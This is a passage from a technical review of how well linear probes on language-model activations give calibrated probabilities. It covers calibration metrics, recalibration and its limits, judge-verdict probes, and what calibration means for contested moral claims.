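The closest existing work with graded moral targets is Huang, Kwak and An's *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models to reason about moral scenarios in four steps, and had another model describe each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories, such as 40 for duties and 30 for consequences. They trained linear probes to predict these proportions from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. At the best layer, the divergence between the predicted and assigned proportions was 0.123 for Llama and 0.137 for Qwen. Baselines that used only the typical proportions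 for each step had divergences of 0.159 and 0.165.

This shows that, in large models, a linear probe can learn something from graded moral targets, though the improvement is modest. The targets describe which theories a piece of reasoning draws on, not whether a moral claim is true or how many people accept it.

The 300 disputed actions that Kozlowski and colleagues assembled could form the basis of a direct test. Their current labels are an AI model's predictions, so the test needs human answers:

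1. Ask about 50 people with varied political views whether each action is acceptable. Include some uncontroversial actions, and set aside a few people's answers for testing.
2. Train four linear probes on the same activations using cross-entropy, one for each of the four targets. Keep opposing actions on the same side of the split between training and test data.
3. Rescale the scores of the majority-label probe with a sigmoid fitted to separate votes on actions outside the test set.
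4. Train another probe on shares assigned to the wrong actions. If it does as well as the probe trained on the correct shares, that probe hasn't learned which actions are disputed.
5. Compare all the probes' outputs with the answers set aside, on actions that weren't used in training.

Step 3 matters most. If the rescaled majority-label probe does as well as the one trained on shares, graded targets improve only the scale of the outputs, and researchers could get the same benefit by rescaling an existing probe. If the probe trained on shares ranks actions more accurately by how many people accept them, training on graded targets has produced a better direction.

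The test should also include a classifier that uses only the words of each action, like Garg's. Some topics divide people more than others, so a probe could estimate the share by recognising that an action involves abortion or gun ownership, without representing whether the action is acceptable. Testing the probe on topics excluded from its training data would show whether it has learned more than this.

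## Can a probe's output be read as a probability?

An output of 0.7 can be read as a probability if about 70% of the statements that receive it are true. Passing a score through a sigmoid doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to compare the probe's outputs with labels that weren't used to train it. For factual claims, outputs are often close to the observed frequencies on statements similar to the training data, and less reliable elsewhere. For normative claims, researchers first have to decide what the outputs should match.

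### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a probe's outputs and the observed frequencies. Researchers sort statements into bins by output, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and add up the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of statements in the bin) × |average output − share that are true|

Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for 60 statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.2 for 40 statements, of which 8 are true. The gaps between the output and the fraction of true statements are |0.9 − 0.75| = 0.15 and |0.2 − 0.2| = 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The result depends on the bins. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others put equal numbers of statements in each, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

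The Brier score is the squared-error loss averaged over test statements. For statements with output p, of which a share q are true, it has the two terms derived earlier:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures calibration, and the second measures discrimination, which is how well the probe separates true statements from false ones. The second term is zero if every group of statements with the same output is entirely true or entirely false. The table shows both terms for three probes, each tested on equal numbers of true and false statements.

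| Probe | Outputs | AUROC | ECE | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for true statements, 0.7 for false ones | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 for everything | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 for a group that is 80% true, 0.2 for a group that is 20% true | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Probe A has a perfect AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks statements, but the statements it scores at 0.7 are all false. Probe B is perfectly calibrated but does not help distinguish true statements from false ones. Any probe can reach an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 by giving every statement the same score, equal to the overall share of true statements, so a low ECE means little without a measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

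### Recalibration and its limits

Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.7 with 0 repairs Probe A. Recalibration makes this kind of replacement using a curve fitted to labelled statements. Besides Platt scaling, researchers use temperature scaling, which divides every score by one constant, and isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. Isotonic regression can correct more irregular errors but needs more data. The labelled statements have to be held out from the probe's training, because overconfident outputs can look justified on statements it was trained on.

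A recalibration curve is only valid for the mix of statements used to fit it. Suppose half of the held-out statements are true, and 80 of the 100 that receive an output of 0.8 are true. In a new collection of the same size, only a fifth of the statements are true, but the scores within each class are distributed as before. True statements are now 0.4 times as common and false ones 1.6 times as common, so 32 true statements and 32 false ones receive an output of 0.8. That output should now be 0.5, although the probe's AUROC hasn't changed. A researcher who knows the new share of true statements can correct for it, but people don't agree on what share of contested claims is true.

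The scores can also shift when the style of the text changes, as they did when moral probes trained on plain sentences were applied to short stories. A new calibration curve can fix this if the new style lowers every score by the same amount, but not if it changes how the statements rank. Jayabahu cites work in which a change of style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and other work in which context both rotates and rescales the truth direction. Recalibration can undo the rescaling but not the rotation.

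Methods that don't use probes have the same weakness. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one calibration method did well on its own kind of data, but on different mathematics problems it was less accurate than the model's raw token probabilities.

### Truth probes on compound statements and questions

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained four kinds of probe (logistic regression, difference in means, a small neural network and a support vector machine with Platt scaling) on simple statements about six topics. The probes' AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B with random weights and 1 with the trained weights, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

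The first tests measured how well probes ranked true statements above false ones. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded for all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe only had to do better than chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse on "or" for three topics.

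The researchers then measured calibration on questions with proposed answers, still using probes trained only on simple statements. Adding solved examples to the prompt generally improved the ranking of answers, but it improved calibration only for the support vector machine on trivia questions. When the prompt included a passage to answer from or summarise, several probes ranked answers better but became less well calibrated, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The support vector machine was the best calibrated overall, but it was also the only probe with a separate Platt-scaling step, so its advantage may come from the scaling rather than the hinge loss.

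They also used this probe to filter trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe scored 80.3% of the answers above 0.5, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. Filtering raised accuracy, but the probe still rated most wrong answers as more likely true than false.

### Probes on language-model judges

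The most detailed calibration results come from a related task, predicting whether a language-model judge's verdict is right. Developers use these judges to grade other models by choosing the better of two answers to a question. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for this task on 4,000 examples, minimising the Brier loss. The probes read the activation at the last token in a middle layer.

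Half of the examples were correctness tasks with one objectively right answer. The other half were human preferences, where a verdict counted as right if it matched a person's choice. The researchers compared the probes with the confidence the judge stated in words and with the share of ten repeated verdicts that agreed with the majority. Training did not include JudgeBench or RewardBench. The table gives the ECE for two of the eight judges.

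| Test | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, ten verdicts | Llama 70B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated | Qwen 32B, ten verdicts | Qwen 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

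Compared with stated confidence, the probe cut Llama 70B's calibration error by about four fifths on correctness and about three fifths on preferences. It also had a lower error than stated confidence on preferences for Llama Scout, a 109-billion-parameter model (0.058 against 0.089). For Qwen, ten repeated verdicts did slightly better than the probe on preferences but needed about ten times as much computation.

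The probes did worse on RewardBench, where the judges are more accurate. Llama 70B was right on 89% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 66% of the preference pairs and 60% to 75% in the correctness tasks. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and consider this useful where a wrong verdict has serious consequences. The result also fits the effect of changing the mix of easy and hard items, because a probe trained on hard items, where the judge is right less often, will tend to give outputs that are too low on easy ones.

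On JudgeBench, the Llama 70B probe was well calibrated but barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Its AUROC was only 0.58, about the same as that of stated confidence, so its low calibration error must come largely from its average confidence being close to the actual accuracy. Qwen's probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.71.

The preference results are the closest to contested claims. If 60% of people prefer the answer that the judge picked, and each label records one person's choice, the calibrated output is 0.6, even if the judge's verdict is firm. A probability on this task describes how likely a person is to agree with the judge, not whether the chosen answer is better by any other standard.

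### Did the Brier loss make the difference?

The main comparison can't show whether a probe's output can be read as a probability. The probes used activations and 4,000 labelled examples, while the stated confidence used neither. The researchers also prompted the judges to voice doubts before each verdict, so a probe could have relied partly on hedging words visible in the text.

A second experiment changed the loss and kept the rest of the set-up. The table gives the ECE for Llama 70B.

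| Test | Cross-entropy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| Human preferences | 0.164 | 0.037 |
| JudgeBench | 0.218 | 0.062 |
| RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.120 |

The Brier loss looks much better except on RewardBench. But both losses are minimised at the true probability, so such a large gap needs another explanation, which may be how the researchers turned scores into probabilities. They report clipping the probe's raw score to between 0 and 1. That suits a probe trained with squared error on the raw score, but one trained with cross-entropy needs a sigmoid, which turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 2 into 0.88. Clipping would turn those scores into 0 and 1. If the researchers clipped both probes' scores, the comparison makes cross-entropy look worse for a reason unrelated to training.

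A fairer test would pass both probes' scores through a sigmoid, tune the regularisation separately for each loss, and recalibrate both probes on the same held-out verdicts. Until someone runs that test, the results are clearer evidence for training probes on labelled verdicts than for using the Brier loss.

### Bayesian probes

A Bayesian linear model has a probability distribution over possible weights, rather than the single set of weights in an ordinary probe, so its predictions also reflect the uncertainty that comes from limited data. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) used such models to predict each layer's activations from those of the layer before. They fitted one set of models to questions the language model had answered correctly and another to questions it had got wrong. For a new question, they compared how well the two sets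 predicted the activations and used a sparse logistic regression to turn the comparison into a confidence score.

They tested the method on multiple-choice exam questions with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the method with an ordinary probe and with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, before and after isotonic regression.

| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after |
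|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer probability | 0.81 | 0.124 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary probe | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bayesian method | 0.81 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3 8B | Answer probability | 0.65 | 0.258 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary probe | 0.83 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | Bayesian method | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.023 |

The Bayesian method added almost nothing to the ordinary probe, and a simpler version without Bayesian weights did about as well. The answer probabilities were badly calibrated at first, but recalibration made them at least as well calibrated as the probes. That removed nearly all of the probe's advantage for Llama, but for Qwen the probe was still far better at separating right answers from wrong ones, a difference that recalibration can't change.

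### Why do probes beat direct questions?

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier by comparing linear probes with the models' answers to direct questions in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by under 1 to over 20 percentage points. In most disagreements, the probe, the answer or both were unsure, though some researchers had read such gaps as a sign that models "lie". The probes did better largely because their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

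The probes had also been trained on labelled examples. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions and answers, asking the model directly beat the probe by 6.9 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another, but lost by 1.7 on the third.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case of a misplaced threshold in a newer model, Qwen3 0.6B. They asked it whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Much of that information was already in the model's output, since the gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the model's threshold by an amount fitted on other logical structures raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's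 AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores.

The correction also worked on new logical structures, but half of the conclusions were valid in every test. The experiment therefore didn't include a change in the proportion of valid conclusions, which is the change that most easily breaks recalibration.

Probes don't always predict correctness better than a model's stated confidence once that confidence has been recalibrated. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from a question alone how often a model would answer it correctly. On trivia questions, the probe for Olmo 3 7B had a Brier score of 0.110 (lower is better), against 0.184 for stated confidence after isotonic regression. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence scored 0.081, better than the probe's 0.103. A fair test of a truth probe should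 therefore compare it with the model's own stated confidence, recalibrated on the same labels.

### Calibrated to what?

All of these results come from comparing outputs with a known answer or a recorded choice. For moral claims, there are several possible standards of comparison, and the same probe can do well by one and badly by another.

Suppose 60% of people accept each of 100 moral claims. The majority label is "true" for all 100, and a probe trained on these labels outputs 0.95 for each claim. Its calibration error is |0.95 − 1| = 0.05 against the majority labels and |0.95 − 0.6| = 0.35 against individual judgements, 60% of which are "true". The table compares this probe with one that outputs 0.6.

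| Output | ECE, majority labels | ECE, individual judgements | Brier score, majority labels | Brier score, individual judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.3625 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The first probe looks excellent by one standard and poor by the other. The second has a perfect ECE against individual judgements, but its Brier score is still 0.24, because no single output can match people who disagree. Yang and colleagues prove the same relation for a model that gives different answers to one question. The Brier score against single answers equals the score against the model's average accuracy plus the variance of the answers. In the example, the first probe's Brier score of 0.3625 is the sum of 0.1225, which is due to the probe's own error, and 0.24, which is due to disagreement among people.

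Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the problem occurs in real data. They used sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. A hypothetical classifier that predicted the votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25 against majority labels, worse than the 0.14 of a real classifier. Temperature scaling against majority labels cut the real classifier's ECE to 0.03, but only reduced its average distance from the votes from 0.26 to 0.22.

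More data doesn't help if the labels discard the disagreement. In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) simulated a model whose probabilities were exactly right and tested it against labels rounded to 0 or 1. Its ECE was 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 examples. Leznik instead compares the average output in each bin with the average graded label, which gives the exact model an error of 0. Leznik also argues that ECE favours an overconfident 0.99 over a correct 0.51 when the labels are individual outcomes. This is wrong when a bin contains enough outcomes, because the error is then 0.48 for the 0.99 output and 0 for the 0.51 output.

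Averages within a bin can still hide large errors. If 90% of people accept half of the claims and 30% accept the rest, a probe that outputs 0.6 for everything has an ECE of 0 against individual judgements but is off by 0.3 on every claim. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance between the model's output and the human judgements for each item. This requires many annotators per claim, because with only ten and a true share of 0.6, even a perfect output of 0.6 would differ from the observed share by 0.12 on average.

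Moral truth is another possible standard, but nobody can compute a probe's error against it without first settling the moral questions. Suppose a probe outputs 0.95 for each of 100 moral claims. Its calibration error is 0.05 if all the claims are true and 0.95 if all are false. A moral realist could accept that the probe is calibrated to public opinion but deny that this is relevant to whether its outputs are right. Describing a probe as calibrated on moral claims is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states whose judgements its outputs match.

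### What an output of 0.5 can mean

An output of 0.5 for "Eating meat is wrong" has at least three possible explanations, and the number alone can't distinguish them.

A probe output near 0.5 may mean that the model is unsure. To test this, researchers can ask the model for a verdict many times in different wordings. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, and *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 to estimate how often a model was right. For a moral claim, researchers can measure how consistent the verdicts are without deciding which is correct. For a factual claim, they can also add the missing evidence to the prompt. If the probe's output then moves towards 0 or 1, and irrelevant text of the same length doesn't move it, the 0.5 probably reflected missing information.

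The probe may be too weak to detect a steady verdict that the model has. Comparing the probe with the model's own scores for "yes" and "no", and with a new probe trained on claims of the same kind, can test this. If either separates the claims and the original probe doesn't, the original is too weak. Villuri and colleagues made a similar comparison on a task that required tracking an ant's moves across a grid. On long paths, the model's scores had an AUROC of 0.54 and a purpose-built probe reached only 0.58, so there was little for any linear probe to find. The comparison needs labels. For contested moral claims, the model's own steady verdicts could serve as labels, but the new probe would then detect the model's opinion.

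A probe may output 0.5 for a divisive claim because it tracks how people are split. Testing this requires human answers to claims ranging from nearly unanimous to evenly divided. The probe's outputs should rise with the share of people who accept each claim. If it also gives 0.5 to claims that nearly everyone accepts, its 0.5 for a divisive claim matches the split only by coincidence. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) uses a related comparison to decide when a classifier should abstain. It estimates how a crowd would answer and withholds the classifier's verdict if the classifier's output is far from that estimate. With an optional term, it also withholds verdicts when the crowd and the classifier agree but are both undecided.

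The table shows the expected results if only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Model's repeated verdicts | New probe trained on the model's verdicts | People's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure | Vary | Near 0.5 | Any split |
| The probe is weak | Steady | Near 0 or 1 | Any split |
| The probe tracks a split in opinion | Steady or varied | Follows the model's verdicts | About even |

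A probe may output 0.5 on a claim for more than one reason. A model trained on text from both sides of a dispute may give unsteady verdicts, and a probe trained on statements about cities may also work poorly on the disputed topic. Repeating the tests on uncontroversial moral claims would help separate these explanations, because people aren't split on those claims and the model's verdicts should be steady. If the probe still outputs 0.5, it most likely doesn't work on moral claims.
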